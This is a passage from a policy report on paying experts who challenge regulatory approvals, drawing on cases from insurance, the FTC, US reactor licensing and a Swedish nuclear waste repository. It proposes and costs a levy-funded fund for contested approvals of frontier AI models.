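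Even so, the challenges would not have to achieve much to justify the fees. The $5 billion in savings that Consumer Watchdog claims over 23 years averages about $217 million a year, and the group received $1.4 million in fees in 2025. If its work caused even 1% of those savings, policyholders gained more than the fees cost. This leaves out what insurers spent on responding and any harm from slower decisions, which could include families being unable to find an insurer. In 2023 State Farm, California's largest home insurer, stopped selling new home policies in the state. It blamed building costs, growing catastrophe risk and the price of reinsurance. Critics of Proposition 103 also blame slow approval of rate rises, and challenges can add to the delay.

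The threat of a challenge also seems to affect what insurers request. Consumers can insist on a hearing if an insurer asks to raise personal rates by more than 7%, and insurers have often asked for 6.9%. They evidently want to avoid hearings, but that doesn't mean the increases they originally planned were excessive. An insurer can also ask for another 6.9% later.

### The Federal Trade Commission's programme

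An expert's influence is much harder to measure in disputes about product safety or deceptive advertising, which produce no single number like a rate of return. The best American example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which writes rules against unfair business practices. In 1975 Congress gave it the power to pay people who took part in its rulemakings, and $1 million to do so, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. The money could cover lawyers, expert witnesses and other costs. A group had to be unable to pay for itself and had to represent an interest that was necessary for a fair decision and that nobody else would represent adequately.

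The FTC had not asked for or expected this power. It gave the programme to its Bureau of Consumer Protection, whose lawyers also drafted the proposed rules and defended them at hearings. The bureau had a reason to prefer groups that agreed with it, so the FTC set up a committee with members from other offices to advise on awards.

*Kept Critics* (1981), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that the FTC had paid out nearly $2 million by mid-1981. GAO, the federal audit office, reports in *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* that for 1979 the FTC expected to commit at most $375,000 to the programme and spend about $93,000 running it. At that maximum, administration would cost about 25 cents for every dollar committed.

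Reason reported that groups that wanted more regulation received 95% of the money between November 1978 and May 1979. Senator John Danforth asked the commissioners how much went to people who told them they were "all wet". The law caused part of the imbalance, because businesses that opposed a rule could usually afford their own lawyers and so did not qualify. But the FTC could have looked harder for consumer groups that thought a rule would raise prices, or for small firms that could not afford to take part.

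In *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings* (1981), the law professor Barry Boyer evaluated the programme's work up to January 1979. He read the FTC's files, watched hearings, interviewed staff and participants, and surveyed witnesses. He concluded that the paid participants performed as competently as the unpaid ones. But he could not tell whether the paid participants had changed the final rules, because he had no objective measure of any participant's influence. He also thought that Congress had never decided whether it wanted expert evidence or the views of a wider range of ordinary people, and that the FTC would be criticised whichever it favoured.

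The FTC preferred to fund single-issue groups over general consumer organisations, partly because it hoped to hear more varied views. But few single-issue groups applied, so the large organisations kept winning money. Critics in Congress also complained that the single-issue groups were unrepresentative. Only three of the 16 individuals who applied in their own names received any money, and two of those got less than $300.

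ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure and paid for Boyer's study, found in 1979 that the FTC was running the programme faithfully and efficiently. Congress still restricted it in 1980, limiting each recipient to $75,000 per rulemaking and $50,000 a year and reserving a quarter of the money for small businesses. In 1981 the FTC dropped its proposal to restrict advertising to children, although all seven groups it had funded in that case wanted some kind of action. Congress appears to have removed the FTC's power to fund such groups in 1994.

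### How challengers fared in reactor cases

Contested reactor hearings are more like AI approvals than price reviews are, because the main dispute is often about safety. The best count of their outcomes comes from Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), which covers applications filed between 1966 and 1974 for permits to build 116 reactors. Challengers contested about four fifths of the 92 cases that ended before 1977, but only a third of the cases had what she called major, well-funded intervenors. The government did not pay any of these intervenors.

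Cohen recorded how the judges resolved each kind of issue that challengers raised. She also estimated how many months each kind added to the wait for a permit, adjusting for the year of the application. The table shows both results.

| Issue | Rejected or left for another proceeding | Estimated change in waiting time, in months (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the environmental review | 21 of 25 | +6.4 (3.4) |
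| Environmental damage | 14 of 22 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 20 of 24 | +0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents | 18 of 18 | +11.2 (3.5) |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 14 of 14 | +7.1 (3.2) |
| Hearing procedure | 21 of 40 | −3.7 (2.9) |

Challengers failed on 87 of 103 non-procedural issues. They won only four major points, all environmental. Most of their other successes were small changes or orders for more tests or monitoring. The judges ruled all 18 accident issues unsuitable for an individual case, without finding the challengers wrong, usually because the NRC had dealt with the subject in a general rule.

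The accident issues were nevertheless associated with the longest delays. Their estimate is more than three times its standard error, whereas an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. Procedural objections, which the industry often called a stalling tactic, did not lengthen cases in these figures. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the agency's uncertainty about safety. The judges could have dismissed the accident issues immediately, but they let the parties discuss them at length.

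The objections may not have caused the extra 11 months, because challengers may have raised the issue of accidents mostly at plants that already worried the staff. At Duke Power's Catawba plant, where the permit took 35 months, both the staff and the judges were concerned about the emergency cooling system. Some uncontested cases were just as slow. The Forked River plant in New Jersey waited 37 months, including 26 that the agency spent assembling a panel of judges. The second reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania was contested but got its permit in 18 months.

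If the objections did cause the delay, the delay cost far more than the experts did. Cohen cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each month of delay cost $3.6 million, about a third of 1% of the price of a plant, so 11.2 months would have cost about $40 million in dollars of the time. A full intervention cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Whether it is worthwhile to pay experts therefore depends much more on how they affect the timetable than on their fees.

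Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for recent decades. Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, a report for a group that promotes advanced reactors, says contested hearings sometimes take a year or more, but doesn't say how many contentions were filed, admitted or won. Finan also cites an estimate that mandatory, uncontested hearings typically delayed licences by about six months. Bowen, Ponangi and Burns (2023), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, treat these separately from contested hearings, a distinction that matters when using these figures. Finan attributes much of the delay for the new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia to the approval of the reactor design.

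Challengers have occasionally won outright. In 1997 a licensing board refused to license a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana, partly because the NRC's staff had not properly examined whether race had influenced the choice of site. The NRC's commissioners later reversed part of that ruling, but the company gave up the project in 1998. In 2012 a board ruled that the company planning a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland was ineligible for a licence because a French utility owned the whole company. Neither victory depended on showing that a reactor design was unsafe.

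#### Why a low success rate is hard to interpret

Opponents of funding can read Cohen's table as evidence that most objections were weak. The Carolina Environmental Study Group, for example, listed 223 issues in its challenge to Duke's McGuire plant, and the judges admitted about a dozen.

The same group's next case, at Catawba, suggests a lack of resources instead. The group had no lawyer, and it agreed to a fast hearing at which it would submit all its evidence in writing. It then asked the judges to accept some technical journal articles as established fact. They refused because the articles did not meet the legal test, and the group could not present any of the radiation evidence it had collected. The judges had warned it about going ahead without a lawyer. We cannot judge from their ruling whether the evidence was sound.

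A company may also fix a problem before anyone rules on it. Cohen lists the Hope Creek reactor in New Jersey as uncontested, but the company had moved it there from Newbold Island after a contested review concluded that too many people lived near the first site. The agency required design changes in every permit application it reviewed up to 1978, but it is rarely clear from the rulings who prompted those changes. Cohen thought the staff prepared better when they expected opposition. An appeal board wrote in 1974 that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial issues that judges later examined.

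A count of wins can hide how many contentions were correct. Suppose challengers file 100 contentions and 20 are correct. The company fixes 12 of the problems before a ruling. Of the other eight, challengers lose five because they have no expert and win three. The official record would show three wins in 88 rulings, or about 3%. It would show the same if challengers had filed 88 contentions, only three had been any good, and companies had fixed nothing.

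To separate the explanations, researchers would have to track each contention from filing to final decision and record every change to the application. Independent engineers could then judge the rejected contentions without knowing who filed them. If most were technically unsound, more funding would mainly lead to more failed contentions. If many were sound but poorly presented, paying for experts should raise the success rate.

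Some challengers also win an argument without changing the decision. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that the agency reviewing the second reactor at Nine Mile Point in New York had to consider whether saving energy would make the plant unnecessary. The agency eventually agreed to consider it and then approved the plant. Shortly afterwards, the company delayed construction by a year because demand for electricity had fallen unexpectedly.

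### Copper canisters in Sweden

Sweden has for many years paid environmental groups to follow plans for a spent nuclear fuel repository at Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm, so readers can trace a particular objection from a laboratory to a government decision. SKB, a company set up by the owners of the country's reactors, plans to put the fuel in copper canisters with walls five centimetres thick and surround them with clay in granite about 500 metres underground. The fuel will remain dangerous for around 100,000 years, so safety depends heavily on how fast the copper corrodes.

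From 2005, environmental groups could apply for money from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which reactor owners finance through a fee on their electricity. The groups received around 3 million kronor a year between them, or roughly $350,000, and the host municipalities received separate support. Much of the groups' money went to MKG, an office that the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation and other groups had set up to examine the plans. The steady income let MKG employ people who knew the project well, read SKB's reports and took part throughout the case.

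#### The dispute over corrosion

Chemists had long held that copper hardly reacts with pure, oxygen-free water. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper in such water gave off hydrogen, which suggested that it was corroding. Few people took much notice, but the argument became public in 2007, when he published new experiments with Peter Szakálos and Gunnar Wikmark. If they were right, groundwater could corrode the canisters even after the repository had run out of oxygen.

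SKB disagreed and paid for further experiments, including some at Uppsala University, where researchers found no lasting corrosion of this kind. Critics questioned whether those experiments matched the original ones. SKB also had copper samples in hot clay at its underground laboratory at Äspö, and MKG pressed the company to dig up the oldest packages and publish the results.

#### The court's opinion and the government's approval

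SKB applied for permission in March 2011. The national radiation safety authority reviewed the application under nuclear law, while the Land and Environment Court in Nacka examined it under environmental law. Both would advise the government, which would make the decision. At the court's main hearing in the autumn of 2017, MKG and other groups argued against the application, and researchers from the Royal Institute of Technology also gave their views on copper.

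The court and the authority published their advice on the same day, 23 January 2018, and disagreed. The authority recommended approval. The court accepted much of SKB's case but said the government should not permit the repository unless SKB produced more evidence that the canisters would last. It named five uncertainties:

- corrosion in water without oxygen;
- pitting caused by sulphide, a sulphur compound in groundwater;
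- cracking caused by sulphide in copper under stress;
- hydrogen making the copper brittle;
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and brittleness.

SKB sent the government further evidence in April 2019. Later that year it dug up two of the Äspö packages, which had been underground for about 20 years. SKB said the results supported its safety case, while MKG pointed to corrosion on some of the samples. The radiation authority again found the evidence sufficient for this stage. The municipality of Östhammar, which could have vetoed the project, voted for it in October 2020. The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, four years after the court's opinion. The court issued the environmental permit in October 2024, and SKB began work on the site in January 2025.

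#### How much of this was due to the money

The groups lost in that SKB is building the repository with copper canisters, but the court's opinion forced SKB to produce more evidence about the canisters before the government decided. Whether that was worth a four-year wait depends on how serious the uncertainties were. The objections did not cause all of the delay, since the municipality also had to vote and Sweden had an election and a long struggle to form a government in 2018.

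The scientific objection arose without the funding. Hultquist published his first result 19 years before the groups received any money, and as a university researcher he did not need them to pay for his work. Szakálos and his colleagues would probably have continued the argument in journals, and the institute's researchers could speak to the court themselves. The authority and a government advisory council on nuclear waste were also following the research.

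MKG's contribution was more likely to keep the objection alive in the legal process. It followed the case for more than a decade, asked for documents and test results, and made sure that the judges heard the dispute from a party with a right to argue. Scientists rarely have time for that work, and without the fund it might well not have been done. But nobody can say whether the court would otherwise have reached a different opinion.

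Finland is a rough comparison. It chose nearly the same copper canisters for its own repository, and its government granted a construction licence in November 2015. The copper dispute never held up the Finnish licence in the same way. Finland had no comparable fund for environmental groups, but it also had no environmental court hearing like Sweden's, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the money from that of having judges independent of the nuclear regulator.

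### What might carry over to AI, and how to test it

The effect on applicants who expect a challenge is the most likely to carry over to AI approvals. Utilities seem to have put off requests, and insurers kept theirs below 7%. Like them, frontier developers would face the same regulator repeatedly. A developer that expected a competent expert to read its next application would have reason to record its failed tests and claim less, but it might also write vaguer claims that are harder to contest.

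Cohen's results on delay may also apply to AI approvals. They suggest that hearings take longest when the regulator is unsure about a serious danger. That description fits a frontier model's hacking ability better than most modern reactor applications, so a funded challenge to an AI approval could be slow even if nobody tried to stall.

The Swedish case is less encouraging for AI. The scientists did not depend on SKB for their first results, because anyone with a good laboratory can put copper in water and measure hydrogen. Without similar access to a model, funding experts would probably achieve much less than it did in Sweden. The financial savings from consumer advocates do not carry over to AI, because the benefit of a safer model is not a lower price. Jacobs (2024), an article on energy regulation, argues that modest efforts to widen participation can succeed while more ambitious ones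 generally falter, which is a reason to start with a small programme and measure its effects.

The best way to measure the effects and costs of funded experts would be a lottery. Once an AI regulator held contested hearings, its fund would probably receive more good applications than it could pay for. It could reject the hopeless ones, draw lots among the rest, with at most one group per proceeding, and then compare the proceedings with and without funding. Groups that lost the draw could still take part at their own expense. Because the draw would assign funding at random, the two sets of proceedings should otherwise be similar on average.

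For each case, the regulator would record:

- every contention, and whether the judges admitted it;
- every change the developer made to its application or model after the contention arrived;
- the decision, and how long it took;
- what the challenger, the developer and the regulator's staff each spent.

A panel of specialists who did not know which groups had received money would judge whether each contention was sound and whether each change made the model safer. This would partly address Boyer's difficulty, because the panel could credit a group with a correction that never appeared in a ruling.

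Finding enough cases for the trial would be hard. Suppose that 10% of unfunded challenges lead to a worthwhile change, and that funding raises this to 30%. The trial would need about 62 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Experts for the funded group would cost about $5.9 million at $95,500 per case, the cost of the smaller study of Sol's rating. If funding raised the rate only from 5% to 10%, the trial would need about 435 cases in each group, which could take decades with so few frontier developers.

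The regulator could get more data by drawing lots to decide which claims in an application a funded expert examines. An expert might examine the developer's claim about hacking but not its claim about biological weapons. That would save time, but the claims would have to be distinct enough that work on one did not affect the other. Work on one case can also affect other cases. In the 1970s, challengers who disputed emergency cooling at particular reactors helped bring about rules for every plant. If a funded expert exposed a flaw in a common AI test, developers would presumably fix it in unfunded cases too, and the trial would underestimate the benefit of funding.

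A lottery held after developers apply would also miss any improvement they made because they feared a challenge. To measure that, the regulator could pick some kinds of claim at random, announce a year ahead that it would fund challenges only to those, and see whether developers prepared them more carefully. Even then, a trial of this size could show only whether paid experts find mistakes that the regulator's staff missed, and how much time and money that takes. Disasters are too rare for it to show whether the experts prevent them.

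## Who should pay, who should choose the experts, and how a fund for AI cases would work

A fund for AI cases could award grants by lottery or on merit. Either way, someone has to pay into it and someone has to decide which experts are good enough. People who agree that challengers need experts can still disagree about who should fill these two roles, because an expert may be reluctant to upset anyone who pays her or might hire her again.

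No published proposal appears to apply intervenor funding, technical-assistance grants or a public advocate to contested approvals of AI models. The fund described later in this section is therefore only an illustration, based on programmes in other fields and on AI proposals that would pay for something else.

### Proposals for AI

The closest proposal is in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Licensed verifiers would test AI systems against set requirements, and AI companies would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. An administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses the verifiers, would collect the fees, choose a verifier for each job and pay it. A company could object that a verifier had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its own.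 The fund would also keep a reserve to pay a second set of verifiers when someone disputes a finding.

This would pay for independent testing but not for challengers. A civil-society group would see a public summary of each test and could complain about a verifier's work, but it would get no hearing and no money for its own expert.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) also proposes collecting money from the AI industry in advance, sector by sector, without using public funds. The money would compensate people only after AI systems had harmed them.

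Several recent proposals in Congress would let the government stop a release, which is closer to an approval that somebody could contest:

- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September that would require federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes a board of expert advisers but no hearings for outsiders.
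- Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would also require approval for high-risk systems, and charter fees from AI companies would fund the regulator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each company would have a public-interest advocate on its board.
- Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
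- Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The published accounts of these four proposals mention no money for challengers. Jayapal's board member might hear about a danger early, but directors normally owe duties to their company and could not simply give its test results to a group opposing a release.

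### Who pays

#### Taxpayers

A taxpayer-funded expert has no financial reason to please a developer. But she may have a reason to please the government, because it can cut her funding, as the Department of Energy did to New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group. Government pay scales can also make it hard to recruit specialists, who can earn far more at a developer.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI companies should pay instead, because they create the risks, profit from the products and know more about the dangers than anyone else. That seems fair, although a company with little competition could pass the cost on to its customers. LexBlog notes that California's insurers may do the same with the fees they pay to challengers.

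#### The applicant in each case

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate bundles of mortgages, and a bank that did not get the top rating it wanted could go to another agency. Kalkar and colleagues cite this as a warning against letting developers hire their own evaluators. However, the banks chose the agency as well as paying it. Under Ontario's old law, the applicant paid but a panel decided who got the money and how much, so an expert had nothing to gain by pleasing the applicant.

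If each developer has to pay for the experts who challenge its own application, it has a reason to dispute every grant, and its lawyers can spend weeks doing so. It might also offer a challenger money to withdraw, perhaps $800,000 if the challenge would cost it $1.6 million in expert fees. Some groups would then file weak claims in the hope of such an offer.

#### An industry-wide levy

A levy on all developers weakens the link between who pays and any particular case. The United States funds its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through compulsory fees on public companies and brokers. Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992.

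The drug fees also show how an industry can gain influence over a body it finances. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the companies over its goals, including how fast it reviews drugs. An AI levy on similar terms would let developers bargain over how much scrutiny they would finance. A permanent formula in the statute would be safer.

Thousands of companies share the cost of the audit regulator, but an AI levy might fall on only five or six. If one developer supplied 40% of the money, experts might worry that the fund would lose that share if the developer went out of business or persuaded Congress to exempt it.

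#### Philanthropy

Donors can pay for experts without waiting for a law. They already support many of the groups that evaluate AI models, and critics have attacked some of these groups for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have financed much of AI safety research (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces money from billionaires who have invested in AI companies to charities and from there to evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about an evaluator of oil companies with the same connections to BP and Shell. He says his point is about the structure and how the public sees it, and he does not show that a donor ever changed a finding. Such connections are still a serious problem for an expert witness, because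 the developer's lawyer would ask her about her funding in front of the judges.

Donors also decide which dangers get attention. A donor who worries mainly about human extinction may pay to test Sol's hacking ability but not to test whether a robotaxi stops for a wheelchair user.

Developers could provide the money themselves, as Meta did for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. To cover six years of the board's costs, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it could not take the money back after a decision it disliked. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

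The levy seems the best of the four options for a permanent fund, mainly because the fund wouldn't depend on any single applicant or government budget. Donors could reasonably pay for a pilot before Congress acts, if the challengers disclosed who the donors were.

Whichever source pays, experts will also depend on developers for access to their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits whose staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A legal right of access would relieve experts of that worry.

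### Who chooses the experts

#### The regulator

A regulator knows which evidence it lacks and can choose experts quickly, but it would be choosing its own critics. California's insurance department has recently argued over this with Consumer Watchdog, the most frequent challenger there. A chart of 2025 cases listed the group in 24 and the only other challenger in two, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California takes aim at intervenor process* (2025).

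The department proposed new rules on when challengers get paid. Consumer Watchdog (2025) objected that a group that agreed with the department would get nothing, because it had duplicated the department's work, while a group that criticised the insurance commissioner might lose its fees. It called this "Heads, I win, tails you lose". It also complained that the commissioner's office had taken fee decisions away from the department's administrative judges, making the commissioner "judge and jury".

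The group would benefit from easier payment, and the department amended the rules after these first objections, then sent the amended rules for final legal review in 2026. But the dilemma could arise with any regulator that decides after a case whether its critics were useful.

#### A separate panel

A panel that has no part in the approval decision avoids most of that problem. Kalkar and colleagues would give its members fixed terms, make them disclose conflicts and have them step aside when necessary. Companies and would-be verifiers could give technical advice but not vote.

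Finding panel members would be difficult. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that many evaluators share social circles with developers' employees and think alike about AI risks. A panel drawn from that community might sincerely regard an unusual critic as incompetent. The panel should therefore include some people who have judged technical evidence in other fields, such as aviation or medicine, and who have no need to defer to famous AI researchers.

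#### The challenger

If somebody else picks the residents' hydrologist, even an excellent one may spend her time on a part of the application that does not worry them. Letting challengers choose their own experts avoids this.

A group that chooses its own expert may pick her because she already agrees with it. It may also lack the knowledge to judge whether a confident expert is a good one. English civil courts address the first problem by giving every expert witness a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the client. An AI fund could adopt that rule and require its experts to report every test they ran, including tests that supported the developer.

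Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to start without a preferred finding. That requirement is right for a body that decides whether a system passes, but it is too strict for a challenger's expert, whose job starts with a suspicion. The judges can take her suspicion into account if she has shown them all her results.

#### A pre-approved pool

A pool is a list of experts whose skills, finances and security arrangements somebody has already checked. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes several such lists kept by European Union bodies, including one for the board that coordinates data protection authorities. Members should be paid. Many experts interviewed for the paper said that payment helped people give enough time and widened the range of people who could serve. The Commission's own expert groups normally reimburse only travel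 and living expenses.

California could soon have the beginnings of a pool of AI experts. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. SB 813 has the Government Operations Agency designate verification organisations, a role the earlier version gave to the attorney general. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Neither law makes these experts available to challengers, but a fund could use the lists of designated organisations and registered auditors.

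Whoever controls admission to the pool can exclude people they find inconvenient from every future case. A legislature can go further and name a single recipient. The Wisconsin Legislature's 2021 draft *Intervenor compensation* would have made utilities finance one group, the Citizens Utility Board. Naming one group saves time but leaves no rival that could replace it.

A combination would probably work best. A separate panel would decide which challengers get money, and each challenger would pick its expert from the pool. A challenger could also hire someone outside the pool who passed the same checks on conflicts of interest and security.

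### Preventing misuse

#### Conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators, would bar frontier developers from owning or governing the evaluators they admit, and would bar those evaluators from accepting any payment that depended on their findings. The payment condition would exclude the arrangement in the Diablo Canyon case, where the experts' income depended partly on whether the regulator found their evidence persuasive. An AI fund should pay experts for completed work, whatever they conclude.

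*Frontier AI Auditing* adds public registers of conflicts and a waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits. These rules are sensible for challengers' experts too, but strict versions would shrink an already small pool of experts. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If every developer insisted on the same restriction for experts in hearings, a fund might need separate experts for each company.

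#### Duplicate challengers

If five groups want to test the same claim about hacking, the fund could pay for one set of tests and give all five the results. But it should not force them to share one expert if they disagree about what the results mean, since the judges may learn most from that disagreement.

The panel should check for duplication when it awards the grants, and only among the challengers. A group cannot know at that point whether the agency staff will later adopt its argument. If the fund takes the money back when they do, it penalizes the group for making a sound argument before the staff did.

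#### Competitors and bad faith

A developer could use a friendly nonprofit to delay a competitor's release and learn the competitor's secrets from the nonprofit's expert. California's proposed insurance rules would make challengers disclose their conflicts of interest and their funding for the previous two years, according to the University of San Diego's *The Department of Insurance Continues Rulemaking to Address Intervenor Compensation* (2026). An AI fund should also ask challengers about free computing and model access, which can be worth as much as a cash donation. A rival developer could still take part openly at its own expense.

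The California rules would also let other parties object to a group's eligibility. Objections could expose a front group, but a developer could also use them to use up the time available. The panel should therefore decide objections within a few days, and recover the grant if new facts later show that the group lied.

It is harder to stop people from making claims they do not believe. Making every losing challenger pay the developer's costs would scare off honest groups as well as dishonest ones. A gentler approach is for the fund to pay for experts in two stages, before and after the judges admit a contention. A challenger who only wanted to cause delay would struggle to get past the first stage without a competent expert willing to sign a declaration.

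### An example fund

Suppose a law requires approval for every new frontier model from five developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a count in which leading developers average about two months between releases, so the regulator would receive about 30 applications a year. The fund gives each of 20 groups a first-stage grant for 100 hours of expert work. The judges admit ten of the groups' contentions, each about a different application.

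Expert work in each admitted case costs $95,500 in the low estimate and $1,608,000 in the high estimate, based on the earlier budget for testing Sol. That budget excluded lawyers, so the table adds 200 hours of legal work at $250 an hour to the low estimate and 1,000 hours at $500 an hour to the high estimate. Administration is 25% of the grants, roughly the share expected for the Federal Trade Commission's programme in 1979. The number of cases and the lawyers' hours and rates are assumptions.

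| Annual cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage grants to 20 groups | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Expert work in 10 admitted cases | $955,000 | $16,080,000 |
| Lawyers in 10 admitted cases | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Administration | $438,750 | $5,420,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,193,750** | **$27,100,000** |

If the five developers together earned $100 billion a year from AI, a levy proportional to revenue would take about 0.002% of that revenue in the low case and 0.027% in the high case. The table below compares this levy with dividing the high total equally.

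| Developer's annual AI revenue | Proportional levy, high case | Equal share, high case | Equal share as part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $135,500 | $5.4 million | 1.1% |
| $20 billion | $5.4 million | $5.4 million | 0.027% |

The smaller developer in the table is at the revenue threshold in Anthropic's legislative framework. An equal share might be a real burden for a company of that size, especially one losing money. The proportional levy is fairer, although it makes the fund depend more on the largest developers.

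If each attempt by the model cost $2,500 instead of $250, the high total would rise to about $61 million, or 0.06% of the developers' combined revenue. A delay could cost much more than that. A developer with $20 billion in revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so losing a tenth of its sales for five days would cost as much as the fund spends in a year in the original high case. Developers would probably object much more to the hearings than to the levy.

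The fund would need a reserve, because several difficult cases could arrive in the same month. Kalkar and colleagues recommend collecting fees and settling the rules for unused money and refunds in advance. If the reserve ran out, the panel could draw lots among the remaining groups.

#### When approvals take weeks

Under the NRC's 237-day timetable for complex cases, a developer that releases a model every two months would have three more models ready before the decision. Congress might therefore give an AI regulator much less time, perhaps six weeks.

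A fund that starts from nothing in each case would hardly work in six weeks. If the panel takes one week to award a grant and the group takes three weeks to find and hire an expert, two weeks are left for the study. The low-cost study needs 12 weeks of one person's work, so it would take six people to finish in time, even if the judges needed no time for the hearing. The high-cost study would take 48 people.

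A standing pool of experts would save most of the lost time because its members would already have security clearance, signed confidentiality undertakings and a working set of tests. If the panel awarded the grant in three days, four people could finish the low-cost study on day 24, leaving 18 days for testimony, the hearing and a decision.

With about 30 applications a year, one would arrive roughly every 12 days, so cases would overlap. A pool of 12 specialists could handle three cases at once. At the budget's hourly rates, employing them full-time would cost between $3.5 million and $6.9 million a year, more than the whole low-cost fund. But ten quick studies would take only about a fifth of their time. They could use the rest to do four high-cost studies and keep their tests up to date. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes how AI systems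 are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The longer studies would not fit into six weeks even with the pool. The regulator could approve the model provisionally and continue the hearing after release, with the power to restrict or withdraw the model if the challenger won. This would work tolerably for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

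Another way to gain time is to start before the model is finished. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval process for frontier models based on US aircraft certification. While the developer trains the model, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one, to be run after training. The proposal includes no role for challengers, but a law could let them contest the list and the planned experiments during training. An expert could then argue in advance that 30 failed attacks would be too few to prove that a model was below "Critical". The hearing just before release would only have to cover the results.

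### The laws a fund would need

The fund could not start under present American law without at least four new provisions, and the prospects for any of them are uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to affect what passes and when. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. President Trump could also veto a bill.

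The first requirement is a formal approval decision, with an application, published standards and written reasons. The bills from Sanders and Casar would require approval, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release a model without approval unless the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to stop it. A group could ask to join that lawsuit, but there would be no lawsuit if the department saw no danger.

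Outsiders also need a right to contest the decision. Congress could open the agency's hearings to any group with a well-supported claim, even if the model had not injured its members. But Congress could not waive the constitutional requirement that a group show an injury to appeal to a federal court. A group might therefore get a hearing, lose because of a bad ruling, and have no way to challenge it. An appeal board inside the agency, independent of the officials who approve models, would partly solve this problem.

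The third provision would give the challenger's expert a right to test the model and read the developer's records under a protective order. The law should also protect employees who answer the expert's questions. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

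Congress would have to authorise both the levy and the grants. A federal agency must normally hand any money it receives to the Treasury unless a statute says otherwise, so the law would have to let the agency keep the money as well as charge developers. If the 1992 ban on paying intervenors covered the agency, the law would also have to lift the ban. A state could try to create its own fund first, but both the Senate draft and Anthropic's would override some state AI laws, possibly including one that created a fund.
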